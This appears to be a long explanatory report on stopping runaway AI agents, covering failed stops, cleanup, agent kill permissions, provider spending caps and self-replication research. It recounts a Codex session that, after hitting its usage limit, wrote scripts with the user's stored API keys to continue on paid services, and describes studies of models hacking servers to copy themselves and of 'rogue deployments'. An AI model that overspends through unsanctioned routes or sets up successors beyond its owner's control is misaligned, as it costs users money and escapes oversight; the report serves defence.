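Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* lists several ways to detach from a background session in Claude Code, including `/exit` and pressing Ctrl+C twice, all of which leave the session running. A single Ctrl+C cancels only the current response or shell command. To stop the session, the user has to type `/stop` inside it, run `claude stop` from a shell, or press Ctrl+X on its row in the list of sessions.

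A user who tries to quit an ordinary session while its subagents are working sees a warning, and one of the options moves the work to the background and exits. A user in a hurry could pick that option and leave a runaway going out of sight. Claude Code's `/fork` command copies a conversation into a new, independent background session with its own row, which the user should stop separately.

Quitting Codex ends all its subagents, so it needs no cascade. The user still has to check for leftover helper processes and any sessions running in the cloud.

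### Stops that failed

Stopping an agent can leave processes it started still running. In the report *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, a user asked Cursor's agent to run a command that does nothing for five minutes, pressed the stop button, and compared the process lists from before and after. The command was still running, with systemd as its parent process. This happened in a build from September 22, 2025 and again in one from a week later. This is one person's report about old versions, but the test is easy to repeat. The user also warns of two builds running at once in the same code folder, which can happen if the agent starts again after a failed stop.

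A user of Google's Antigravity reports a different failure in *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*. Test runs that had printed their final results still appeared as running, and the buttons for stopping and cancelling them did nothing and showed no error. The leftover processes were named `log`, so a search for the test program's name would have missed them, and the user had to force-quit them. The user also warns that the agent may launch duplicate commands because the old ones still look active.

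Cursor's command kept running after the stop, and Antigravity's task list showed work that had already finished. The machine's process list and the model provider's usage records are therefore better evidence of what is still running than the product's own status display. A short check can also miss a live session. A Claude Code session that repeats a task with `/loop` sleeps between runs, so if it wakes every 30 minutes, a five-minute check will usually find no activity.

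Stored records can also make finished subagents appear to be running. After a restart, OpenClaw may still hold old links between parents and children. It ignores these links after a set period if nothing else shows that the child is running, so that it doesn't bring back what its developers call "ghost children".

A stop order can also reach the wrong agent if the framework finds agents by name. Suppose the framework loses track of an agent called "tester" while it is still running, and a new agent takes the name. An order to stop the old tester would kill the new one and leave the old one running. A late correction meant for the old tester would also reach the new one, which might then act on instructions for a different job. Operating systems have a similar problem because they reuse process numbers.

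The remedy is to give each agent an identifier that the framework never reuses for another. OpenClaw includes a random one in each subagent's session key. When a user moves a conversation to the background under a name already on the list, Claude Code adds a number to the name, and a separate session ID lets the user attach to the right session.

Some features restart work that an operator thought was over. When an operator opens a Claude Code session that stopped responding after the computer was asleep, the supervisor restarts it and continues the interrupted response. Attaching or replying to a session whose process has exited also restarts it. An operator can check a session's latest output in the preview panel without attaching.

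If Claude Code can't deliver a reply to a background session, it saves the text and sends it as the next prompt when the session's process starts again. An instruction to keep going, typed before the operator noticed a problem, could therefore arrive after the stop. Deleting the session from the list leaves the conversation on disk, and it can still be resumed as a running session.

### Clearing what is left

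The operator should delete schedules first because they can start new agents during the cleanup. If a schedule is due within minutes, the operator should pause it when blocking spawning and delete it later. Queued retries should be cleared next, along with saved prompts and undelivered results, since these can give a finished agent new work.

The operator should remove rented machines only after the agents have stopped. If someone had deleted the DN42 agent's servers while it was running, it might have treated the missing servers as another failed deployment and rented more. The operator should look for leftover machines in the cloud provider's inventory, because an agent that creates duplicates by mistake may not have a full list of them. A deleted server may also be replaced automatically if a scaling rule is still active.

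Operators usually revoke credentials last because the cleanup may need them. If an operator revokes the only login that can delete the machines, the machines keep running and the charges continue. An operator with a separate administrator login for the cleanup can revoke the agents' access much sooner. If an agent is actively causing damage, it is better to revoke its access immediately and clean up afterwards.

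Revoking a key used only for model calls stops every agent that depends on it, on any machine, so an operator who can't find all the agents can use this as an emergency block. It also stops healthy agents that use the same key. In OpenClaw, removing one agent's own login may not stop it, because the agent can fall back on the shared logins. The operator would have to revoke those too, which could cut off every agent on the server.

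### Who may stop whom

So far a person has given the stop order, but agents can stop other agents too. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, propose a rule for when they may. In their notation, κ(*a*) is the set of powers that agent *a* holds, *E* is the set of parent-child links, and *a*₀ is the main agent. The rule is

Terminate(*a*, *b*) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(*a*) and ((*a*, *b*) ∈ *E* or *a* = *a*₀).

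Under the formula, an agent may stop another only if it has the power to kill and is either the other agent's direct parent or the main agent. But the sentence after the formula gives a broader rule, under which a parent can stop any of its descendants. Suppose the main agent starts A, A starts B, and B starts C. Under the formula, A can stop B but not C, so if B crashes, only the main agent can stop C. Under the broader rule, A can also stop C, which a cascade stop needs when an agent in the middle has died.

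Cai and colleagues tested OpenClaw for four kinds of fault. They treat all four as security problems and assume an attacker already controls one agent, but each fault can also interfere with an ordinary attempt to stop the agents.

| Fault | How it can hinder a stop | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent inherits too much of its parent's memory | A bad instruction survives in the children after the parent has gone | Pass on only the parts of memory that the child's role needs |
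| Nothing limits a subagent's tools to its role | A subagent with a narrow job can start work that outlives it | Register each agent's permitted tools and check every call |
| A child's information goes out of date | A correction given to the parent never reaches the child | Keep a shared log of changes for the child to check before it acts |
| One subagent can stop another with the same parent | A confused agent can end a healthy one, or one that monitors the others | Send the request to the parent for approval |

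Subagents working from out-of-date instructions are probably the most common problem for ordinary users. Someone who tells the main agent to forget about a task may reasonably expect its subagents to stop, but a subagent that is already running will keep following its original instructions unless the framework sends it a cancellation.

Cai and colleagues tested whether one subagent could stop another by having OpenClaw's main agent start two. One reported the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes, and the other updated it every ten seconds for an hour. When they told the first subagent to end the second, it found the second and ended it mid-task. The framework didn't check whether the first had any authority over the second.

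They then repeated their tests with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and reproduced the faults with all five. They conclude that the framework causes the faults and that changing the model wouldn't help. That seems right for the missing permission check, since a framework that never checks permissions will allow whatever a model tries to do. But the paper doesn't give success rates, so we don't know how often each model would comply with a bad request. OpenClaw has also changed since the tests. The tested version withheld the tools for spawning and listing sessions from subagents, but the current one gives them to any subagent that hasn't reached the depth limit, so the results may not apply to it.

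Cai and colleagues also looked at two other open-source frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes. In both, subagents do one job and return a result, and a user can't hold a continuing conversation with them, so the test in which one subagent stopped another can't be run. The frameworks also pass less of the parent's memory to subagents. But subagents can still work from outdated information, and neither framework formally ties an agent's tools to its role. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to missing features, so it could disappear as the frameworks add features.

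The main defence is a register of permissions. When an agent starts, its parent records what it may do and can't grant it permissions the parent lacks. Software outside the model checks each action against the register, which is much more reliable than asking a model to respect its limits. But an agent with shell access might end another agent's process with an ordinary system command, so the checks have to cover shell commands too.

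Nobody can change an agent's entry in the register after the agent starts, which is a drawback in an emergency. Cai and colleagues chose this so that an attacker can't add permissions later, but it also prevents an operator from using the register to revoke running agents' permission to spawn, the first step in stopping a runaway. OpenClaw's adjustable depth limit is better in this respect. A register that let an operator remove permissions but never add them would keep most of the security benefit.

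Requiring a parent's approval to stop an agent has a similar weakness. A monitoring agent that notices a runaway sibling has to ask their shared parent for permission to stop it, but the parent may have crashed or may be the agent that keeps spawning. If the parent doesn't answer after a short wait, the request should go to the main agent, and then to a person. The approval rule applies only between agents, and a human operator should be able to stop any of them.

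### A halt across a whole company

OpenAI has the largest stop system with public details. Its *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs, including the agent runs it uses to train and test models. The system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. According to a report in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten it.

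This design largely avoids the race with the thirteenth agent because nobody has to list the agents. A new subagent also needs a model, and the system should refuse its first request if that request carries the stopped job's identifier. An agent that started work under a different identifier, or used another company's model, would keep running.

If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. An outage therefore also halts jobs that are working normally, which is reasonable in a laboratory but would be harder to accept in a service that customers rely on. According to 凤凰网, the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and is expanding to its other research. The company's public services have separate shutdown procedures, so Control Room wouldn't stop a runaway agent on a customer's laptop.

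OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's wider safeguards, from training to public release. They include the 35-second halt and an automatic stop if monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Two months earlier, a training run had failed to stop automatically, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

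The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitoring system orders the halt, so they don't include the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. A fast agent can still do some damage in 35 seconds. The accounting agent that made 15,000 calls in under an hour would have made about 146 more in that time, at a cost of roughly $490.

Cutting off a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending a message, deleting a file or renting a server. If its last output started a long database change, ordinary software may keep making that change after the model is cut off, with no agent left to notice if something goes wrong.

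## Capping what a task can spend

A spending limit, like revoking a key, can stop agents that nobody has found, because every agent has to call a model and every call costs money or uses up an allowance. A provider's limit ended two of the cases described earlier, Codex's goal mode and the failed image job.

Many spending limits don't stop a task from overspending, though. Some only send an email. Others rely on billing data that is hours old, cover only one session when the task opens hundreds, or draw on a balance that refills automatically.

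### Alerts, late data and automatic top-ups

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls. A spend alert sends a notification when spending reaches a chosen amount but lets calls continue, while a hard limit makes further calls fail with an error. A monthly limit is a hard limit only if the customer also turns on a switch labelled "Enforce a hard limit", so an account can show a $600 limit and still allow calls beyond it.

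OpenAI's limits have also changed over time, so old advice about them may be wrong. The forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes older OpenAI wording that described a project's monthly budget as a soft threshold and said calls would continue past it. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user remembers limits that stopped traffic until OpenAI removed them.

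An alert also can't arrive before the billing data does. According to Amazon's documentation, quoted in *AWS Budgets Has a 24-Hour Delay. Your Bedrock Bill Doesn't* (Celikkanat, 2026), budget alerts typically arrive within 24 hours after spending crosses the threshold. For the accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in under an hour, such an alert could have arrived most of a day after the money was spent.

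Some spending alerts don't cover the service that incurs the charges. Speed (2026) reports in *Bedrock and a hard place* that an AWS customer ran up $30,141.33 in April 2026 by using Claude Opus through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. The customer had set up Amazon's anomaly detection with a $100 threshold a month before first using Bedrock. But AWS (2026) didn't announce until August 19 that this detection now covered other companies' models on Bedrock, such as Claude, so the alert probably didn't apply to the April charges.

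Prepaid credit should be the simplest hard cap, because calls fail when the credit runs out. Automatic top-ups remove that protection. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes a software executive, Branden Jenkins, whose account bought another $1,000 of credit whenever it ran out. Jenkins noticed the spending after a weekend of coding had already cost $1,000.

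Anthropic offers a similar feature, which buys credits when the balance falls below a chosen amount. On its team and enterprise plans, an owner can also turn on usage credits, which let a user who reaches the subscription limit continue at pay-per-token prices. Both features are convenient for someone at a keyboard, but they remove a limit that would otherwise have stopped an unattended agent without any setup.

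### How far spending can pass a cap

Even a real cap doesn't stop spending immediately. If agents spend *r* dollars a minute and the cap takes effect *D* minutes after they reach it, they can overspend by about *r* × *D* dollars, plus the cost of any calls still running. The accounting agent spent about $833 a minute, so if software had checked its spending against a cap once a minute, the agent could have exceeded the cap by about $833.

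Google's caps on its Gemini models take longer. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports a delay of about ten minutes, during which customers pay for any overspending. That would be $8,333 at the accounting agent's rate, or $100 at the rate of a developer in the article whose charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes. A customer choosing a cap should therefore consider the fastest rate at which the agents could spend, rather than their usual rate.

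Checking the balance before every call does not prevent overspending when agents run in parallel. Suppose a task has $1 left and 50 agents check the balance at the same moment. Each finds $1 and makes a call that costs $2. Together they spend $100, which is $99 more than the task had, whereas a single call would have overspent by only $1.

The remedy is to reserve the money before the call. The software locks the balance so that only one agent at a time can change it, subtracts the most the call could cost, and then sends the call. With $1 left, it refuses all 50 calls. With $11 left, it lets five agents reserve a total of $10 and refuses the other 45. If a call costs less than the reserved amount, the software returns the difference.

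In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran three subagents on a shared budget of 0.06 cents, with each call costing 0.023 cents. When the subagents checked the budget before a call and recorded the cost afterwards, all three passed the check and together spent 0.069 cents. This happened in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation of 0.031 cents per call, only one subagent could start, and no trial went over budget. Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the trials were nearly identical. They show that the fault can occur, but they don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

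Khan also catalogued 110 reports from public GitHub pages, 63 of them confirmed overruns. Eleven reports belong to the group with this fault, and 27 are retry loops. The two people who sorted the reports agreed only moderately on the groups, so the counts are rough, but they fit the earlier finding that loops are more common than spawning.

Reserving money can make the software refuse tasks while money remains, because it has to assume that each call will cost as much as it possibly could. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times what calls actually cost. In one run of 40 tasks with a cap of five cents, it completed 22 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only 4.04 cents. All 40 would have cost about 7.3 cents, which is more than the cap. The reserved amount can also be too low for models that reason before they answer, since providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that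 a limit on answer length may not cover.

### The session that found another way to pay

A cap stops an agent only if the agent has no other way to pay. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a Codex user describes dividing a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions in July 2026. The sessions ran on a flat-fee subscription, with instructions to continue until they finished. One session reached the subscription's usage limit, which wouldn't reset for days.

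The session's working folder also held the settings file of the user's app, with live keys for OpenAI's pay-per-token service and for Gemini. The session wrote several Python programs that read these keys and sent the remaining items to the paid services. The user had forbidden it to use ChatGPT's website but hadn't mentioned paid calls. The user expected Codex to ask before spending money, as Claude Code always had.

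The programs made 1,917 requests to OpenAI on July 19 and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. They also used Gemini, but the app used the same key, so the user can't tell how much of the Gemini bill came from the agent.

The account had a $600 spending limit, alerts at 80% and 100% of that limit, and a $600 monthly cap on automatic top-ups. Three top-ups added $329.25 during the incident, and the bill for July came to $812.47, 35% over the limit. That is more than the slight overrun OpenAI warns can happen with a hard limit, so the limit was probably only an alert, either because the user hadn't turned on enforcement or because OpenAI didn't offer it on that account at the time.

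The paid calls didn't appear in Codex's request log, and the user found them on the billing dashboard. Codex logs only the requests its own program sends. When it runs a script, it receives only what the script prints, and it treats the whole run as one shell command. The script is a separate process that connects to the provider directly, and the provider bills its calls to whichever key the script has read. A turn limit or token budget inside Codex wouldn't have counted these calls, and stopping Codex might not have stopped the script.

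OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the company bills such calls separately from the subscription, so reaching one limit had no effect on the other. In this case the subscription limit made things worse, because it moved the work from a flat fee to metered billing.

The user now instructs agents to use no paid services and to stop when they reach a limit. These instructions would probably have prevented this incident, but an agent can ignore or misread them. Removing the keys from any folder the agent can read is more reliable. If the agent's scripts need a model, the operator can give them a separate key with its own hard cap. Another option is a gateway, a program that holds the real key and forwards calls to the provider. Scripts have to go through the gateway, so it can count their calls as well as the agent's.

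### When every loop opens a new session

Many frameworks set limits per session, which don't stop a fault that keeps opening new sessions. *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, a developer's account from May 2026, describes a system in which a coordinating agent welcomed new agents to a network. One new agent had an unstable connection and kept dropping off and returning. Each time it returned, the coordinator sent it the same welcome message, and a bridge program opened a new agent session to handle the message. Every session loaded all its instructions, tool descriptions and stored memory before it did anything.

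In about 15 hours, the system made 5,080 requests and used roughly 400 million input tokens, or about 79,000 per request. No session exceeded its own limit. The agents replied normally, so nothing looked broken, and the developer checked the usage dashboard only once a day. Killing the bridge didn't help because macOS restarted it, so the developer had to unload it from the system's list of services.

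The developer writes that the loop ran 5,080 times, but one message every 60 to 90 seconds makes only 600 to 900 messages in 15 hours. The 5,080 figure probably counts requests, at about six to eight per session. This is still runaway spawning, since each session was a new agent run that nobody wanted. Each session exited after handling its message, so a cap on agents running at once might never have taken effect.

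The bill was only $22.97, because the system used a cheap model from DeepSeek. The developer estimates that Claude Sonnet would have cost about $1,245. This estimate may be too high if it leaves out caching, since every session began with much the same text.

A daily cap of 150 million tokens across the whole system would have stopped the loop on its first day without interrupting normal work. The system normally used about 100 million tokens on a busy day, and it used 262 million on the first day of the loop. The developer instead made the bridge ignore repeated messages and added an alert for unusually fast token use. The first change fixes this bug, but a different bug that opens new sessions would still only trigger an alert.

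### One budget for the whole task

A budget for a task has to cover every agent, session and program that works on it. Microsoft built a system called TokenOps to do this. Each call carries its task's identifier, and a wrapper around the model client records the cost in a ledger that all the agents share.

An early version had a bug that is easy to introduce. Two agents ran as separate processes on a task with a $2 cap, and each process counted only its own spending, so the task could spend $4 while every check passed. In the tree of 156 agents described earlier, the same bug would let a task with a $2 cap spend $312. Microsoft fixed it by moving the count to the shared ledger.

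When a task has used about 80% of its budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it already has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, TokenOps limits the length of the reply or halts the task. After a halt, it refuses all the task's calls until an operator resumes the task. Ordinary software makes these decisions, so a malfunctioning model can't override the cap.

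In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014, or by 78.9%. The number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft compared TokenOps with no controls, so a plain cap might have achieved much of the saving. A run can finish within the cap and still give a wrong answer, and Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't assess whether answers are right.

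By default, each process checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared ledger just after a call. This is faster than reading the ledger before each call, which a stricter setting does, but agents working in parallel can still overspend, as in the example with 50 agents. The wrapper counts only the calls that pass through it, so it would have missed the Python programs in the Codex case.

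Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, divide the money in advance instead. If a parent has a budget *B* and gives its subagents budgets *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the rule is

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*.

The rule applies at every level, so a tree of agents of any size has no more to spend than its first agent started with. Wang uses the same principle for risk. Ye and Tan also suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs and returning unspent money to a shared pool. For example, an agent with $100 could hold back $10 and give nine subagents $10 each. If one spends only $4, the other $6 goes back to the pool.

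Dividing the budget also limits how much an orphaned subagent can spend. If a subagent with a $10 share loses contact with its parent, it can spend at most $10, provided that something outside the subagent enforces the limit.

Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research tasks with three agents each. The agents' shares never added up to more than the total, but this mainly shows that the software worked, since it was designed to reject any division that broke the rule. One agent had a limit of 40,000 tokens but used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software can act only between calls, because the provider doesn't report the full token count until a call finishes.

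In another experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second reviewed it. With up to six rounds and no token limit, the agents used an average of 34,606 tokens. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, the average fell by 90% to 3,461. A few extreme runs probably account for much of the difference, because the standard deviation without the token limit was about 73,000 tokens, roughly twice the average. The agents solved 37 problems with the tighter limits and 42 without them. That gap could be chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

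Returning unspent money to the pool is risky when a subagent stops responding. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a task is allowed to make two payments, one by worker A and one by worker B. B makes its payment, and A sends its own, but the reply to A gets lost. The parent assumes that A has died and gives its allowance to B, which pays again. Then A's payment goes through, so the task has made three payments.

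Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep the money reserved, even after a timeout, until a trusted record shows whether the payment happened. If no such record turns up, some money may stay locked for good. They proved that the rule keeps spending within the budget under stated assumptions, and tested it with simulated crashes and lost messages, but not with live models. The proof assumes that every payment goes through a gateway that enforces the rule, so it again doesn't cover a script with its own key.

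### Hard caps at the main providers

Until frameworks offer budgets for whole tasks, most users depend on their provider's spending caps, which are usually monthly and apply to accounts, projects or users. Google introduced its caps for Gemini on March 16, 2026 (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*), and later extended them to other services. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that these caps use estimated costs at list prices, because actual costs can take more than a day to appear. New calls stop at the cap, but calls already running finish, and the customer pays for them.

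Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit* lists monthly limits for organisations and for workspaces, which are subdivisions of an organisation's account. Anthropic also allows daily and weekly limits for individual users on its Enterprise plan. A daily limit is much safer for unattended agents, because a runaway agent can use up a month's budget in one night. Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a similar monthly limit for each workspace, but there is no limit until a customer sets one.

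AWS lets customers set a spending limit on a project and stops the project's resources when spending reaches the limit. For Bedrock, AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* warns that alerts alone don't stop spending and recommends pairing each budget with an action that does. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* adds that Bedrock has no built-in cap for individual users. Its workaround blocks a user about an hour after the spending. A version that reads call logs blocks the user almost immediately and costs about $12 more a month to run.

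| Provider | What a customer can cap | Weakness with runaway agents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organisation or project, monthly | Only an alert until the customer turns on enforcement |
| Anthropic | An organisation or workspace, monthly; Enterprise users, daily, weekly or monthly | Automatic top-ups and usage credits can keep paying up to the limit |
| Google Cloud | One of four services in one project, monthly | Servers and storage keep running and charging |
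| AWS | A project | Stops all the project's resources, including healthy ones |
| Mistral | A workspace, monthly | No cap by default |

A customer can approximate a per-task budget by creating a separate project or workspace for the task, with its own key and hard cap. This cap covers only one provider, so an agent that also has a Gemini key, as in the Codex case, needs a second cap.

A monthly cap can also let a runaway start spending again, because Google and OpenAI both restore service when the next month begins. If an orphaned agent has been retrying failed calls since the 20th, its calls will start to succeed on the 1st, and it will have a full month's budget to spend. The operator still has to find and stop the agent before the cap resets.

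### When a cap stops useful work

OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt production traffic. A limit on a whole organisation covers every project, so one runaway agent could use up the month's budget and shut down the company's customer service chatbot. Separate limits for each project prevent this, as long as the agent can't access another project's API key.

Lifting a cap in a hurry can be risky too. If a customer manually lifts one of Google's caps, it won't take effect again that month unless the customer also raises the amount. Someone who lifts it to restore a website could therefore leave the runaway agent with no cap. Services may also need up to an hour to recover.

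Stopping a task partway can waste the money already spent on it. If a job needs $10 and has a cap of $9, the user pays $9 for an unfinished result. Starting over with a higher cap brings the total to $19, whereas a framework that saves its progress might need only a little more than the missing dollar. A halted agent also can't shut down the machines it has rented, so software that doesn't need a model should handle the cleanup.

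Past runs are a good guide to where to set the cap. A cap of ten times rulestack's median run would have let most of its runs finish and stopped the 23-hour run less than a quarter of the way through. But if that run was simply a large job, the cap would have stopped useful work.

One reply to the Codex user's post suggests, as a compromise, that the agent ask permission to spend a fixed amount on the task. The user agrees that a simple yes-or-no prompt would be worse, because people would soon click through it without reading. If nobody is there to answer, the task has to wait.

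## Whether an orchestration bug could start ungoverned agent activity

An orchestration bug is a fault in the software that starts, tracks and stops agents. The bugs described so far mostly wasted money and memory. A bug would start ungoverned agent activity only if it left behind an agent that met six conditions at once.

| Condition | Does an ordinary bug supply it? |
|---|---|
| The agent still reaches a model | Usually, because its connection settings stay the same |
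| Someone's account still pays | Usually, until a hard cap or an empty balance stops the calls |
| Its credentials still work | Usually, because many keys last until someone revokes them |
| It still has something to do | Sometimes, if the task is impossible or keeps coming back |
| It can restart or replace itself | Often, but almost always on the same machine or account |
| Nobody notices | For hours or days, and longer if the agent is cheap |

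A single API key often gives an agent its model access, its funding and its login. The bug that orphans the agent doesn't change the key, so the agent usually keeps all three until somebody revokes the key or the money runs out. If the money runs out, the agent may only pause until a top-up or a new billing period lets its calls succeed again.

Most orphaned subagents probably finish their tasks and stop before the money runs out. But an orphan may keep running if its task is impossible or if a bug keeps creating more work, as in Codex's goal mode and the overnight loop of welcome messages.

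A supervisor process or a nightly schedule can restart an agent without any initiative from the agent. Both usually depend on the same machine or account as the original agent, so an owner who shuts that down also stops the replacements.

An expensive leftover agent eventually shows up on a bill, though the team with the two looping agents took at least 11 days to work out what it was paying for. An agent that wakes once a day and spends a few cents could run for months before anyone asked what it was, and it might never be noticed.

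The conditions also tend to hold or fail together. If each held independently with a 50% chance, only one leftover agent in 64 would meet all six. But suppose a developer sets up a nightly agent with its own server and API key, charges it to the company's card, and then changes jobs. That agent may meet all six without any bug, as may any detached agent whose owner has forgotten it. Bugs are therefore most worrying in accounts that people already neglect.

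### When a line of agents dies out

Every leftover agent stops sooner or later, because a machine fails, a key expires or somebody kills the process. Activity can continue past that point only if the agent has left successors. Let *m* be the average number of successors an agent leaves before its own shutdown, counting only those that the shutdown doesn't also stop. Starting from *A* agents, generation *n* then has an average of

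*A* × *m*ⁿ

agents. If *m* is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before, and the line dies out. If *m* is above 1, the line can grow. Wang's authority reproduction number has the same threshold, but it counts agents that receive real-world authority, whereas *m* counts agents that outlast a shutdown.

Suppose a bug leaves 100 agents running.

| Generation | Agents if *m* = 0.5 | Agents if *m* = 1.2 |
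|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 120 |
| 2 | 25 | 144 |
| 5 | 3 | 249 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 619 |
| Total, 0 to 10 | 200 | 3,215 |

Both values of *m* are illustrative, not measured. At 0.5, the original 100 agents lead to about 100 more in total, while at 1.2 the tenth generation alone has about 600 agents.

When there are only a few agents, chance strongly affects whether their lines survive. If successors appear randomly and independently (a Poisson distribution), a line that starts from one agent has about a 69% chance of dying out even at *m* = 1.2. With ten starting agents, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 2%. A bug that orphans dozens of agents is therefore more worrying than one that orphans a single agent, provided the lines survive or die out independently.

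Subagents usually aren't successors in this model. A tree may hold thousands of subagents, but if they all use one key, revoking it stops the whole tree, so the tree counts as a single agent with no successors. Runaway spawning can make a leftover agent much larger and more expensive without raising *m*.

The value of *m* also depends on how quickly people react. If a leftover agent sets up one lasting successor every ten days and survives for twelve days on average, *m* is 1.2. If better monitoring cuts its life to five days, *m* drops to 0.5, even though the agent is just as capable.

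### Whether agents can set up successors

To keep running after its predecessor's account closes, a successor agent needs a machine, a model and a way to pay for both. It could be a full copy, which includes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), or a light copy, which consists of the agent's instructions and notes and calls a company's model over the internet. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, puts the files that define an OpenClaw agent at about 50 KB. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one expert puts the weights of an open model at about 119 GB, more than two million times as much.

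A light copy is easy to make, but the model's provider can cut it off. A full copy needs expensive hardware but can run without a provider's servers.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so counting refusals as failures would lower its rate to 15%.

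In one demonstration, a small open model called Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and spread through three servers in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next server. The researchers had set up each server with one deliberate weakness, no other defences, and hardware able to run the copy.

Claude and GPT can't copy their own weights, so they installed a larger Qwen model instead. This makes the 81% less alarming, because the copy has Qwen's abilities, not Claude's. When this Qwen model ran the attack, it succeeded in 19% of runs at the first server and in 9% and 6% at the next two stages. A copy that makes one attempt would thus produce 0.06 to 0.19 successors on average, and it would need 6 to 17 attempts to bring *m* above 1, even against servers this weak. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs and would need only 4 attempts. Open models have improved since the spring,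 so the number of attempts needed is probably lower now.

An orphan could more easily make a light copy, where the obstacles are mostly practical. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on the separate steps with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. In 2025, the models it tested could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks and set up deployments that lasted. By the third quarter, AISI found that several of the skills were improving, though only in controlled, simplified environments. Those results are more than a year old, and they may have understated the models' abilities even then. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) argues that earlier evaluations hadn't brought out the models' full abilities.

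Identity checks are a serious obstacle for orphaned agents. To outlast its owner's account, an agent needs an account that the owner doesn't control, and opening one with a large cloud provider usually requires a verified person and a payment card. An agent may be able to avoid these requirements by using a host that offers small machines for free, and *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that such machines would be enough to run a light copy. Someone would still have to pay for the copy's model.

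### Why most leftovers stay within reach

The best reason to expect an orphaned agent to stop running is that nearly everything it needs comes from one owner, whose name is on the cloud account, the model API key and the payment card. The owner can cut the agent off, and so can any of the three companies providing these services. *Personality Self-Replicators* identifies hosting, model access and funding as the main places to intervene against agents that copy themselves. That essay is mostly about agents that have already escaped their owners, whereas an ordinary orphan still depends on its owner's accounts.

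Growth also makes a line easier to find. If each agent in the growing example cost $5 a day, the tenth generation would cost about $3,100 a day. On a single account, that would set off alerts, reach a spending cap or max out a card. A line could avoid this by spreading over many accounts, but it would need access to them.

Some security experts doubt that self-replicating models are a pressing danger. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted by Live Science, thinks criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic worry. According to the article, moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would also look suspicious. That is a good objection to full copies, but not to a light copy smaller than most photographs. It is harder to answer the objection that Air and colleagues' models were told to copy themselves. An orphan left over from fixing a website has no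 such instruction, and a high success rate in the test doesn't make it likely to try.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar view in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start "rogue deployments", sets of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust. All four companies gave the evaluators access to internal models, but they could redact details and withdraw without explanation, so the report isn't a full audit.

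METR also expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Its assessment ended in March, before the models in the July incident were in use, so it probably understates the risk in late 2026.

### What could carry an agent past its own shutdown

Subagents often inherit far more access than their job requires. This weakens the argument that everything comes from one owner, which assumes that an agent uses only the access someone meant it to have. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran a scripted agent through LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of these three widely used frameworks restricts a subagent to the authority its task needs.

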